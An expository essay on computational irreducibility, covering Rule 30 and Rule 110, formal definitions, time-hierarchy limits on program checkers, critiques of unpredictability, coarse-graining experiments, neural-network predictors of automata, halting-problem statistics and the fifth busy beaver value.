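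Rule 30's centre column does not become periodic in its first billion steps, but this is weak evidence that it never will. Wolfram found a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then stays fixed for at least the next million. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns of Rule 30 can both become periodic. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) rules out period one, in which a column gets stuck on or off forever. The centre could stay off forever only if infinitely many cells to its left were on in the starting row, and a finite starting row has only finitely many on cells. Whether the centre column can have a longer period remains open.

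Condrey also proved that if all the black cells in the starting row lie within w places of the centre, the centre cell keeps its initial state for at most w + 2 rows, counting the first. This bound holds for every finite starting row except the empty one. It shows that some questions about Rule 30 can be answered without running the rule, even if others turn out to have no shortcut.

On the second question, 500,025,038 of the first billion cells are on. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that a cell has exactly a one-half chance of being on when the starting row is random, but the proof does not cover a starting row with only one cell on.

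Wolfram strongly suspects that the answer to the third question, the one about irreducibility, is yes, but a proof would have to rule out every possible shortcut, including ones that use mathematics nobody has invented. He notes that most known results of this kind show little more than that a program has to read its input. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out one narrow type of shortcut. A machine with a fixed, finite memory that reads the binary digits of n from last to first would need at least 8,191 internal states to output the right cell. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) describes a way to look up cells quickly once someone has built a suitable description of the pattern. It leaves open how much computation is needed to build that description, and it doesn't prove a minimum amount for finding a centre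 cell.

*Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* (Natal and Al-saadi, 2024) gives a method for speeding up any one-dimensional cellular automaton and tests it on Rule 30. The method works out in advance what several updates in a row will do to each possible block of cells, so that one look-up replaces several updates. The table doubles with each cell added to the block, so in a run of n updates, the number of updates per look-up can grow only about as fast as the number of digits in n. The gain is small, but it means that even Rule 30 can be predicted faster than by running it one update at a time.

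A "yes" to the third question would also leave open whether some method is much faster than running Rule 30 directly. Running the rule takes about n² updates, and a "yes" would establish only that n steps are necessary. For the millionth cell, there could still be a method that takes one-millionth as many steps as running the rule. Wolfram calls the n-step threshold somewhat arbitrary.

### A definition, and a theorem with an "if"

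Zwirn and Delahaye tried to define Wolfram's idea mathematically. His informal version is that nobody can know row n without going through all the rows before it. This is too strict, because a program could work with the negative of every row, with on and off swapped, and swap them back only at the end. It would never produce the original earlier rows, but nobody would call it a shortcut.

This definition of computational irreducibility allows for machines that compute the intermediate states in a disguised form. Let f(n) be the state after n steps. An *enumerating* machine produces f(1), f(2) and so on in order until it reaches f(n), and T(n) is the time that the fastest such machine takes. Another machine *approximates* an enumerating machine if it produces intermediate results r(1), r(2), up to r(n), and one fixed procedure can convert each r(i) into f(i) in a time that becomes negligible,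 as i grows, compared with T(i)/i, the average time per state. The function f is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes it approximates an enumerating machine.

From this they prove that if f is irreducible, no machine computes it faster than the fastest enumerating machine by more than a constant factor. By the definition, any machine M that computes f passes through r(1) to r(n). Interrupting M at each stage to convert r(i) into f(i) turns it into an enumerating machine, which takes at least about T(n) steps. The conversions take a negligible part of that time, so M itself must need at least about T(n) steps.

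The proof is short because the definition already requires every possible method to follow nearly the same path as the process. The theorem adds only that following this path takes many steps. A method can also take many steps without following the path. Until the 1990s, people assumed that nobody could compute a distant digit of π without computing all the earlier ones. Simon Plouffe found a way to do this for binary digits in 1995, but according to Wolfram it still takes at least about n steps to find the nth digit.

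*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) refined the definition by calling a function *strongly* irreducible if the condition holds for every n, and irreducible if it holds for infinitely many n. The weaker definition includes a function whose even-numbered values are all 1 and whose odd-numbered values are hard to find, so half the values of an irreducible function may be trivial to find. Zwirn also had to assume that each function has a fastest program. Some artificial problems have none, because for every program that solves them there is another that is much faster.

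The theorem covers what would follow if something were irreducible, but so far nobody has an example. In 2011, Zwirn and Delahaye listed Rule 30 and Rule 110 only as candidates. In *Explaining Emergence* (2023), Zwirn still described the existence of any formally irreducible function as an open problem.

The 2011 list shows that a function can seem irreducible when it isn't. Its first entry was 2^n written in base 10. Repeated squaring reaches 2^1000 in fourteen multiplications and skips nearly all the smaller powers. With a fast method of multiplication, this takes far less time than writing out every power in turn when n is large, so 2^n is not irreducible by Zwirn and Delahaye's theorem. Zwirn's 2013 paper describes the same shortcut for powers of 3. It offers candidates that are harder to shorten, such as counting how many of the first n starting patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional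 automaton, still have living cells after n steps.

### Why an infallible checker cannot be fast

An older argument does prove a version of "only by running it". Computer scientists know it as the time-hierarchy theorem, and Pérez-Acle adapts it to the gatekeeper and the safe. Suppose a checker takes any program and any time limit T, and always reports correctly whether the program opens the safe within T steps. Somebody can then write this program:

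```
D:
    run the checker on D's own text, with limit T
    if the checker answers "stays closed", open the safe
    if the checker answers "opens", stop
```

Suppose the limit is a million steps and the checker takes only a thousand to reach a verdict on D. Running the checker inside D slows it down, perhaps tenfold, so D gets the verdict after about 10,000 steps. That leaves enough steps for D to do the opposite, which makes the verdict wrong. The checker can be right about D only if it is still running when D has nearly reached the limit. D then cannot open the safe before the limit, and "stays closed" is correct.

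With a tenfold slowdown, the checker therefore needs at least about 100,000 steps for a limit of a million, and a million steps for a limit of ten million. The slowdown depends on the checker and not on T, provided the computer can run one program inside another efficiently. So the number of steps an infallible checker needs for these programs must grow in proportion to T, as does the number needed to run them.

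A checker can always be correct by running the submitted program for all T steps, and the argument rules out only a correct checker that is much faster. D is also short, because it contains T as a number, and raising the limit to a trillion adds only a few digits. A gatekeeper therefore cannot assume that a short program will be quick to judge. Similarly, Pérez-Acle proves that an infallible checker for programs that use m bits of memory needs nearly m bits itself, or more.

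Pérez-Acle compares two ways to screen programs for a forbidden operation. One is to read each program before it runs. The other is to run it in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and block the operation if it comes up. If reading must always give a correct answer, then in the worst case it takes as long as the sandbox, up to a constant factor. Any method of reading that is much faster on every program will misjudge some programs or leave some undecided.

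This is the best-proved form of the no-shortcut reading. It doesn't depend on any conjecture about nature, and it applies to every possible checker. But it is a worst-case result, so a checker could still be fast on nearly all the programs people submit and slow only on programs like D.

It also cannot show that any single program lacks a quick answer. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that the fastest way to produce one particular result is always a program that just prints it. Somebody has to know the result to write that program, but its existence means that "no shortcut" can be a theorem only about a whole family of questions.

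### What the universality of Rule 110 adds

Rule 110 is universal, so some of these limits apply to it. Zwirn and Delahaye use the time-hierarchy theorem to show that the speed-up anyone could achieve across all inputs of a universal Turing machine grows at most like the square of the logarithm of the running time. A method that quickly predicted Rule 110 from every starting row would also quickly predict everything that Rule 110 can imitate. How much speed-up this rules out depends on how efficiently Rule 110 imitates other systems. Universality also makes some questions about Rule 110's unlimited future undecidable.

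None of this covers a particular starting row. Wolfram himself notes that universality means a suitable starting row exists for any computation, and implies nothing about a given row or how long its outcome takes to find. If every cell is off at the start, Rule 110 keeps them all off forever. A laptop is also universal, apart from its limited memory, but when it is running a clock, anyone can predict what it will display at noon tomorrow.

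No one has proved even that Rule 30 is universal. The proof that Rule 110 is universal builds a computer out of small moving structures visible in the rule's patterns. Rule 30 shows no such structures, and Wolfram doubts that the same approach would work for it.

### All cases, unlimited time or full precision

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that even if a natural process were proved irreducible, it might still be predictable in every way that matters. He goes through the possible meanings of "irreducible" and finds that each rules out prediction only if the prediction must meet some extreme demand.

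If irreducibility is a form of the halting problem, it rules out only a single method that works for all cases. If it is about how computing time grows, it rules out faster prediction only over unlimited time. An example of the second point is counting bacteria that start from one cell and double every generation, with no deaths.

| Method | What it does | Work for 20 generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
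| A | Adds 1 for every bacterium present, in each generation | 1,048,575 additions |
| B | Doubles the total in each generation | 20 doublings |
| C | Computes 2^20 by repeated squaring | 5 multiplications |

Method C jumps straight to the answer, while A and B go through every generation. The lack of a formula like C, which is what some people mean by "irreducible", is not enough to make something unpredictable, because B would still predict the result of A long before A finished.

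Others take "irreducible" to mean that no method has a lower growth rate. Tabatabaei Ghomi adds a method B′, which has the same growth rate as B but does more work in each generation. B always finishes before B′, and so predicts it without having a lower growth rate. Even A, whose growth rate is much higher, finishes before B′ until about the tenth generation. A lower growth rate guarantees an earlier finish only when n is large enough, and the definition doesn't specify how large.

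A third interpretation equates irreducible processes with problems that are *NP-hard*, for which nobody knows a method that stays practical as the problem grows. An example is finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns. By the estimate he cites, a computer built from every atom in the universe would need 10^62 centuries to find the exact answer for 100 towns. But good approximate answers are easy to find, and in one experiment an amoeba found some. This kind of difficulty therefore rules out only exact answers. Tabatabaei Ghomi makes the same point with coarse-graining, which replaces blocks of cells with single cells and can make apparently irreducible automata predictable.

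Nobody applies such standards to real forecasts. Meteorologists use the *Brier score*, which compares the probabilities a forecaster gave with what happened. For each occasion, they subtract 1 from the forecast probability of the outcome that happened and 0 from each of the others, square the results, and add the squares. The score is the average of these sums over all occasions. With two outcomes, it runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for total confidence in the wrong outcome every time.

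Tabatabaei Ghomi imagines two forecasters predicting the weather for ten days, all of which turn out rainy. Both predict rain on the same six days and sun on the other four. The cautious one is always 60% confident, and the bold one always 90%.

| Forecaster | Score on each of 6 right days | Score on each of 4 wrong days | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 | 0.48 |
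| Bold | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 | 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62 | 0.66 |

They made the same calls, but the bold forecaster scores worse for claiming too much confidence. Someone who said "50% rain" every day would score 0.50. The cautious forecaster does only slightly better than that, and the bold one does worse than someone who knows nothing. (Many studies count only one of the two outcomes, which halves all these numbers.)

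The example shows that prediction comes in degrees. Irreducibility could prevent a forecaster from guaranteeing a score of 0 without running the process, but it doesn't limit how close to 0 the forecaster can get.

### What a defender of Wolfram can reply

Wolfram has never denied that approximate prediction is possible. Tabatabaei Ghomi quotes a 1984 paper in which Wolfram wrote that people could put bounds on a certain long-run property of complex automata, though no finite procedure could compute it to any desired precision. A defender can therefore say that the critique applies to philosophers who drew stronger conclusions from irreducibility than Wolfram's mathematics supports.

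One of them is Mark Bedau, who defines an emergent phenomenon as one that people can derive only by simulation, and who later specified that he meant accurate and complete derivation. Tabatabaei Ghomi answers that nobody predicts any physical system completely, so on this definition everything is emergent. This is a good objection to a definition of emergence, but it is weaker against someone who needs an exact answer. A program either opens the safe or does not, and a forecast that gets most of its other behaviour right may miss the step that opens it.

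The complaint about unlimited time also does not apply to every result, since Pérez-Acle's bound holds for each finite time limit T, with the slowdown included. That bound does fit another of Tabatabaei Ghomi's categories, because it concerns a checker that must be right in all cases.

The best evidence for Wolfram's claim is that, for some questions, even probability estimates that take little computation seem to be useless. Wolfram has tried many statistical tests on the centre column of Rule 30 and found no significant departure from randomness. He also tried, without success, to train a neural network to predict it. For many years his company used Rule 30 as a source of random numbers in its software, and no user reported a genuine failure of randomness. No known quick method predicts a single distant cell noticeably better than answering "50%", which has a Brier score of 0.50. This applies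 only to the methods people have tried, and it could change if somebody finds the right mathematics, just as nobody had a formula for the swing of a pendulum before trigonometry.

So Tabatabaei Ghomi is right that irreducibility does not guarantee unpredictability, but it does not follow that every irreducible process is predictable enough to be useful. That depends on the process and on the question. For the centre column, the exact state of the millionth cell looks out of reach without a great deal of computing, but anyone could have guessed that about half of the first million cells would be on. (The number is 500,768.)

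### Cheaper prediction and safer prediction

Few things are known for certain to have no shortcut. They include tasks in which every item of input affects the answer, such as adding up the prices on a receipt, and the task of predicting all programs, or a universal machine on all its inputs, without ever being wrong. No particular run of Rule 30 or Rule 110 is known for certain to lack a shortcut, and neither is any natural process. Wolfram suggests that the weather may be irreducible.

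A forecaster can still get the answer early when there is no shortcut, because irreducibility concerns the number of steps, and a faster computer can go through the same steps in less time. Zwirn and Delahaye note that a modern computer gets the result of an old computer's program before the old computer does. If a program would take a year on the machine that controls a factory, an engineer with hardware a hundred times faster can know the outcome in under four days.

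The forecaster can also get the answer safely. Running a program in Pérez-Acle's sandbox takes about as much computation as running it unrestricted, but the sandbox blocks the forbidden operation, so the gatekeeper learns that the program would have opened the safe without the safe being opened. Wolfram suggests that it may be undecidable whether some type of tumour always stops growing in a given model. A researcher who has no shortcut can still run that model for a simulated thirty years, which takes computer time but doesn't require a patient to have the tumour.

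## Experiments on cellular automata: predicting the pattern without the detail

People who study a gas usually want to know its pressure and temperature, not the position of each molecule. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld asked whether cellular automata can be treated the same way, with a simple rule for the large-scale pattern even where there seems to be no shortcut for predicting the individual cells. They tested this on all 256 elementary rules in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) and extended the work in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

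### From blocks to single cells

To coarse-grain a rule, they cut the row into blocks of N cells and chose a map that turns each block into one cell of a new row. They then looked for a new rule that could update the new row without using the original. For every starting row, running the old rule for N updates and then mapping the blocks had to give the same result as mapping the blocks first and then running the new rule once. When a new rule meets this condition, anyone who cares only about the mapped cells can discard the original row and run the new rule on fewer cells for fewer updates.

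Rule 128 is simple enough to work out by hand. A cell is on after an update only if it and both its neighbours were on before, so every unbroken run of on cells loses one cell at each end. We can group the cells into blocks of two and replace each block with a single cell, which is on only if both cells in the block are on.

| Row | Cells, in blocks of two |
| --- | --- |
| Start | 01 11 11 11 10 11 |
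| After one update | 00 11 11 11 00 00 |
| After two updates | 00 01 11 10 00 00 |

Mapping the last row gives 0 0 1 0 0 0. Mapping the first row gives 0 1 1 1 0 1, and one update of Rule 128 turns this into 0 0 1 0 0 0 as well. The two results match for every starting row, because a block is solid after two updates exactly when it and the blocks on either side were solid at the start. So the coarse version of Rule 128 is Rule 128 itself.

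Other maps fail, such as one that turns a block into an on cell if either of its cells is on. The rows 11 11 11 and 10 10 10 then both map to 1 1 1, but after two updates of Rule 128 the middle block is 11 in the first case and 00 in the second. A rule for the new row would have to turn the middle cell of 1 1 1 into both 1 and 0, so no such rule exists.

Excluding the two maps that give every block the same state, there are 14 two-state maps for blocks of two cells, 65,534 for blocks of four, and more than four billion for blocks of five. Israeli and Goldenfeld checked every two-state map for blocks of up to four cells. They also searched for maps that merge as few block patterns as possible, which produce new automata with many states.

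### What survived the mapping

They found a coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules, including some from each of Wolfram's four classes. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants that swap left with right, on with off, or both.

One useful success is Rule 184, a crude model of traffic on a one-lane road in which each on cell is a car that moves forward whenever the space ahead is empty. Grouping the cells into blocks of two gives a coarse version in which the number of cars in each block (none, one or two) follows its own rule. This version loses each car's exact position but shows where the jams are and how they move.

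Rule 146 produces a random-looking pattern. If each block of three cells counts as on only when all three are on, the coarse version follows Rule 128, which is very easy to predict. A small change to the starting row can alter the Rule 146 pattern over an ever wider area while leaving the coarse row unchanged.

The result for Rule 110 matters most in principle, because Rule 110 is universal, but it is also the most disappointing. Israeli and Goldenfeld could compress its blocks only slightly. With blocks of six cells, they merged two of the 64 possible patterns, which left 63 states. With blocks of twelve, they removed 1,131 of 4,096. The compressed versions drop only details that make no difference later, so in the long run they are as complicated as Rule 110.

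Israeli and Goldenfeld also reduced Rule 110 to Rule 0, which turns every cell off at once. This works because Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, as its rule table shows. If 01010 maps to on and every other block of five maps to off, the coarse row is entirely off from the first coarse update onwards. The forecast that no block will ever be 01010 again is exact and covers the whole future of a universal system, but it is nearly useless. They described this predictable behaviour with the words "however trivial".

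They found a somewhat better case in a universal automaton with 14 states, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. When they filled the gaps in its rule table in a particular way, a coarse version with four states tracked three kinds of persistent structure. But cells in that version never change, so it shows what remains in place and misses the more complicated activity.

### Which hazards a coarse forecast can catch

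Suppose a machine runs Rule 146 and explodes if three neighbouring cells are on together in row 300. Under Rule 146, three neighbouring cells are on only if those three and one more on each side were on in the row before. Each step back adds two cells, so an explosion requires an unbroken stretch of 603 on cells in the starting row, 300 updates earlier. If the starting row has no such stretch, an assessor can rule out an explosion without running the machine, even if there is no shortcut to finding the exact pattern.

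Now suppose the machine explodes if one particular cell in row 300 is on. The coarse version is little help. If it forecasts "off" for the block containing that cell, seven of the eight possible patterns remain, and the cell is on in three of them. The forecast is as accurate as before, but the explosion depends on the state of a single cell, which the map discards.

The same difference exists outside cellular automata. A boiler bursts when the pressure is too high for its walls, and an engineer can calculate the pressure without tracking individual molecules. A program that sets drug doses can kill a patient because of one misplaced decimal point, and no average over the rest of the program would reveal the error. Some hazards depend on both averages and details. The course of a large epidemic may depend mostly on averages, such as how many people each patient infects, while its start may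 depend on whether one infected person boards a plane.

The method does not ensure that the predictable part is the part that matters. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an automaton in which each cell carries a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow Rule 128, and neither affects the other. Keeping only the digits gives a perfectly predictable coarse version of a universal system, but this does not help predict a hazard that lies in the letters.

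So the experiments are evidence against inferring that a case can't be judged at all if there is no shortcut to its exact outcome. That inference fails whenever the hazard is one of the features that survive coarse-graining. The experiments do not show that hazards usually survive, because Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted any map that worked, whatever it preserved. They concluded that the choice of description is partly subjective, since the system limits which maps are valid and the observer picks among them. An assessor has less freedom than a physicist, because the assessor needs a description that preserves the harm to be avoided.

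### Neural networks as predictors

Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for one kind of exact coarse rule, but a neural network, which adjusts its internal numbers to fit examples, might find other kinds of regularity. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton 64 cells wide. He gave it the first part of each pattern and had it predict the continuation.

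The network was mostly right where the pattern was simple. Where it was complicated, the prediction often looked roughly right but had the details wrong, and after a small error it got steadily worse. Predictions improved with more training for a while and then seemed to level off, though Wolfram noticed some sudden improvements and could not rule out more.

Wolfram found much the same with the three-body problem, which is to work out how three masses move under their mutual gravity. He gave a simpler network the starting positions and velocities and had it predict the whole paths. It did fairly well on simple paths and worse as they became more tangled. He considers this further evidence that the problem is irreducible.

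A network's failure to predict an automaton is weak evidence that the automaton's rule has no shortcut. By his own account, every network has assumptions built into its structure, so one network can miss a regularity that another would find. A network may also fail because it never learned the rule, whether or not the rule has a shortcut.

Newer tests distinguish better between these two explanations. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, showed networks eight frames of an automaton on an 8-by-8 grid and asked for the next eight. The networks had never seen the rule and had to infer it from the frames. A standard convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, got 96.3% of cells right, but only 18.9% of its continuations were right in all 512 cells. Even 99.9% accuracy per cell would leave at least one error in about two out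 of five continuations if the errors were independent, which matters for any hazard that depends on a detail.

Small changes in design removed most of the errors. When the convolutional network processed two successive frames together, 99.7% of its continuations were perfect. One network with only 2,600 adjustable numbers made no errors on unseen rules, as long as its input frames contained enough information to determine the answer. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) attributes much of the earlier difficulty to another design choice, the formula that each unit of the network applies to its input.

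But these networks succeed by learning the rule and applying it one frame at a time. Guo and Liu also tested a diffusion model, which normally refines all the future frames together. On the Game of Life, 42.2% of its continuations were perfect. Making it finish each frame before starting the next, without retraining it, raised the figure to 99.9%.

Networks still do badly when they have to predict a later row without working out the rows in between. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested four-layer networks on one-dimensional automata whose rules they had not seen. The networks predicted the whole next row correctly 95% of the time, the row after that 40% of the time, and the third and fourth rows less than 25% of the time. When the networks learned to write out each intermediate row, accuracy stayed above 90% for all four rows.

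The number of layers in a network limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence before it answers. In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) found that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, needed 2 layers to predict one step ahead, 4 for two steps, 7 for three and 10 for four. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small network could predict a cell of Rule 110 after 32 updates. It was fully correct about 10% of the time, which they describe as close to guessing. Letting it process the starting row three or four times before answering raised this to just over 30%.

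These results fit the no-shortcut reading, since accuracy improved when the networks did more computation in sequence. They don't prove it, because the networks were all small and had limited training, and a shortcut could exist that they failed to find. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes further and treats it as established that finding the state of a distant cell of Rule 110 requires simulating every step. The theorem behind this puts the problem in a class that computer scientists don't expect many processors working at once to speed up greatly. That expectation is unproved, and it applies to methods that must work for every starting row, though some rows are easy.

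Predictors can do much better when they don't have to predict the exact path. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), language models can learn how often a chaotic system visits each state in the long run, even when they cannot predict which state it will be in at a given moment. This is evidence against the view that forecasters cannot even give odds for such systems, because those frequencies are what they need to do so.

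### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram explains such partial successes by arguing that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, aspects of its behaviour that can be worked out with limited effort. On this view, science has succeeded largely by concentrating on these pockets. Networks may find ones that people have missed, for example in protein folding, where biologists mostly want the general shape and not the position of every atom.

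An infinite supply of pockets does not ensure that they are useful. The missing pattern 01010 in Rule 110 is a pocket, and there are longer missing patterns that contain no shorter ones, so anyone can keep collecting such facts without learning anything useful. Wolfram accepts that nobody knows in advance how significant the pockets will be for the things people care about. He gives the example of a network that predicts some aspects of the weather well. If tomorrow's rain is not among them, the forecaster has to do the full computation, which may be impractically long.

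### Whether better variables would remove the problem

The physicist Didier Sornette is more optimistic. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), he calls the message of irreducibility misleading and argues that it "reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables". The molecules of air in a room move chaotically, but a short formula relates the air's pressure, volume and temperature. He cites Israeli and Goldenfeld in support, and names Rule 110 as an example of a system that people wrongly treat as unpredictable.

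The 240 successes partly support him, though Rule 110 is a poor example because its simple coarse version preserves so little. The 16 failures are a harder test. Israeli and Goldenfeld at first did not know whether these failures reflected limited computing power or something deeper, but by 2006 they suspected computing power. They argued that the rule for large blocks has an enormous table generated entirely from the original eight entries, so the table must contain many regularities that a coarse-graining map could use. With blocks of two cells, they could coarse-grain about a third of the elementary rules, compared with one in 16 million randomly chosen four-state automata. They expected that almost every automaton could be coarse-grained at a large enough scale, but could not prove it.

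Later searches gave mixed results. *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata* (Magiera and Dzwinel, 2014) found that the proportion of elementary rules with a coarse version rises strongly with block size. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) searched for every way to reduce one elementary rule to another using blocks of up to seven cells. It found 56 new reductions, many of them only to trivial rules, and none for the 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld had been unable to coarse-grain.

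For these 16 rules, larger blocks will never give the trivial kind of success seen with Rule 110, because every pattern can occur. In Rule 30, changing a cell's left neighbour always changes the cell's new state. One can therefore produce any pattern by choosing the last two cells of the previous row freely and working leftwards, picking each cell to give the required result. The other 15 rules have the same property, on one side or the other. Israeli and Goldenfeld expected success at large scales partly because missing patterns become almost universal as blocks grow, and that reason doesn't apply here. A coarse version that keeps something more interesting could still exist.

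Sornette could fairly reply that the test was too strict, because it required local blocks and exact agreement. The gas law meets neither requirement, and Rule 30 also has a simple statistical regularity, since about half the cells in its centre column are on. The 16 failures therefore do not show that Rule 30 is unpredictable at every level of description. But Sornette's claim is hard to test if he can explain every failure by saying that nobody has found the right variables yet.

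## How common unpredictable programs are: proofs, counts and software tests

Every method for judging programs fails on some of them, but the proofs of this do not show how often such programs come up. For a given tester, a *hard instance* is a program on which the tester gives no answer or a wrong one. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) points out that anyone who learns the truth about one hard instance can add it to the tester as a special case. The improved tester still has hard instances, so the repairs never end. An assessor can mostly ignore the problem if only one program in a trillion is hard for a decent tester, but not if one in ten is.

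To study how common unpredictable programs are, mathematicians usually take all programs of a given size, work out what share is hard for some tester, and ask how that share changes as the size grows.

### Machines that fall off the tape

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) proved in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* that a simple procedure correctly decides halting for almost all Turing machines of one common type. The proportion it decides correctly approaches 100% as the number of states grows.

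Hamkins and Miasnikov's machines have a tape with a left end but no right end, and the head starts on the leftmost cell. If the head moves left from there, it falls off and the computation ends, which they count as not halting. To create a random machine with n states, they randomly pick a new state (or a halt), a symbol to write and a direction for each combination of state and symbol.

When n is large, a machine nearly always enters a new state at each of its early steps. The rule for that state is independent of the earlier steps, so the next move is equally likely to go left or right. The head therefore follows a random walk from the end of the tape, and such a walk will eventually step off that end. Half of these machines fall off on the first step. With enough states, about 92% fall off within 100 steps and 99.2% within 10,000.

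The procedure runs the machine for n steps and checks whether it halts or its head falls off the tape before the machine repeats a state. If neither happens, the procedure gives no answer, but such machines become very rare as n grows.

The result is correct, but it has little bearing on interesting programs, because the machines it covers hardly do anything. It also depends on the tape having an end. Hamkins and Miasnikov acknowledge that their argument fails for machines whose tape is endless in both directions, and they call this unsatisfactory. For those machines they could prove only that a procedure can decide at least 13.5% of cases, because that share of large random machines have no instruction to halt.

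### Waiting for a program to stop

In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay prove that for any small probability, one can compute a waiting time after which the chance that a program will stop later is smaller than that probability. An assessor could wait that long and, if the program is still running, bet that it will never stop.

The theorem depends on Calude and Stay's assumption that running times follow some computable probability distribution. No distribution can make all whole numbers equally likely, and any computable distribution makes very long times improbable. Valmari remarks that the result follows simply from this.

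Calude and Stay also give an argument that does not need the assumption. If a program stops at step t, then the program, together with an instruction to count its own steps, describes the number t. So a short program can stop only at times that have a short description. Most large numbers have no short description, although some, such as 10^100, do. The times at which a short program could stop are therefore sparse among very late times.

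This is a true statement about times, but it doesn't show that few programs stop late, because a program needs only one stopping time, and some enormous numbers have short descriptions.

The waiting time in this second argument is also too long to be practical. It grows exponentially with the length of the program, and it exceeds 10^2,097 steps for a 3,484-bit program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Calude and Stay accept that nobody could wait that long and that the answer depends on the computer, since somebody could design one on which a one-bit program carries out the same search.

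### How a language can produce the answer

Valmari uses the phrase "an anomaly stealing the result" for theorems that hold for a reason unrelated to what people wanted to know, such as the head falling off the tape.

Valmari invents a programming language called SpaciousC++ to show how easily hard instances can become rare. It works like C++, but a program stops at once unless its first half is all spaces. People could still write any program in it by putting enough spaces at the front. But nearly all long SpaciousC++ programs lack the spaces, so a tester that only looks for them gives the right answer for nearly every program. The share of hard instances tends to zero, although the programs anyone would want to run are as hard to analyse as before.

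Real programming languages have similar quirks. A random string of characters is almost never valid C++, so if a failure to compile counts as not halting, a tester that only checks whether the string compiles is right about almost all random strings. Nearly all long, valid C++ programs contain comments, which the computer ignores. Valmari also describes 1974 work by Nancy Lynch, who numbered all programs in various artificial ways. With one numbering, the share of hard instances approaches 100% for every tester. With another, it approaches zero for some tester, and with a third it swings back and forth forever.

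A claim that the halting problem is solvable for almost all programs, or for almost none, means little until the reader knows which programs the author counted.

### A share that never vanishes

To avoid these quirks, Valmari considers C++ programs without comments, each paired with an input file, on a computer with unlimited memory. The tester may answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know", but a "yes" or "no" must be right. Valmari proves that for every such tester, the share of "I don't know" answers stays above some fixed positive number once the programs and files are large enough.

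The proof uses a program P that contains the tester and reads its own input file as a number x. P does the following:

1. It lists every pair of a program and an input file that has the same total size as P and its own input file.
2. It uses the tester to count the pairs that the tester can confirm will halt.
3. It runs all the pairs side by side until that count plus x of them have halted, and then it halts too.

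The number x is in effect a guess at how many halting pairs the tester misses, and the guess is always wrong. If it were right, P would halt just after every halting pair on the list had halted. But P with this input file is itself on the list, and a simulated copy of P cannot finish before P does. The number of missed pairs therefore differs from every number that fits in the input file, so it must be larger than all of them. Each extra byte in the file allows 256 times as many numbers, so the number of missed pairs grows about as fast as the total number of pairs, and the share missed does not shrink to zero.

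The proof guarantees only that the share is at least one pair in 256^(s+1), where s is the size of P in bytes. If P were 1,000 bytes long, that would be about one pair in 10^2,411. P has to contain the whole tester, so a serious tester would make P longer and the guaranteed share even smaller. The true share may be much larger, but the theorem doesn't rule out that nobody ever comes across a hard instance by chance.

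In *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited*, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) extend this kind of result to all languages in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. (SpaciousC++ doesn't qualify, because it doubles the length of useful programs.) For each algorithm, the failure rate in these languages stays above some positive number, even if the algorithm tosses coins or sometimes gives wrong answers. But they also prove that for any failure rate above zero, some algorithm does at least about that well at infinitely many program sizes.

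The theorems therefore rule out a tester whose failure rate falls to zero as programs get longer, at least in reasonable languages, but not one that fails on one program in a million. Finding out how often testers fail on programs of the sizes people use requires counting the failures.

### Every five-state machine

The most thorough count comes from the *busy beaver* problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. Radó considered all Turing machines with n states and two symbols that start on a blank tape, and defined S(n) as the most steps any of them takes before halting, ignoring those that never halt. Anyone who knows S(n) can decide whether each of these machines halts, because any machine that runs for more than S(n) steps will never stop. No program can compute S(n) for every n, since that would solve the halting problem, but people have worked out individual values, and S(1) to S(4)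 are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025), a group of mostly amateur researchers who met online proved that S(5) is 47,176,870. Five-state machines have more than 16 trillion possible rule tables, but many differ only in unimportant ways, such as in rules the machine never uses. Leaving out these duplicates reduced the number to 181,385,789, and the group had to determine whether each of the remaining machines halts.

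The machines that halt were easy to identify because they all halt within 47,176,870 steps, which a modern computer can run quickly. For the rest, the group wrote *deciders*, programs that each look for a particular kind of proof that a machine runs forever.

Most of the deciders look for a description that stays true at every step. For example, a machine might start in state A on a blank tape, with its head on a 0 and only 0s to its right. Whenever it reads a 0 in state A, it writes a 1, moves right and stays in A. It halts only if it reads a 1. After every step, it is still in state A, on a 0 with only 0s to its right, so it never reads a 1 and never halts. This proof takes only a few lines, even though the run is endless. A decider searches for such descriptions automatically, and they are usually much more complicated than this one.

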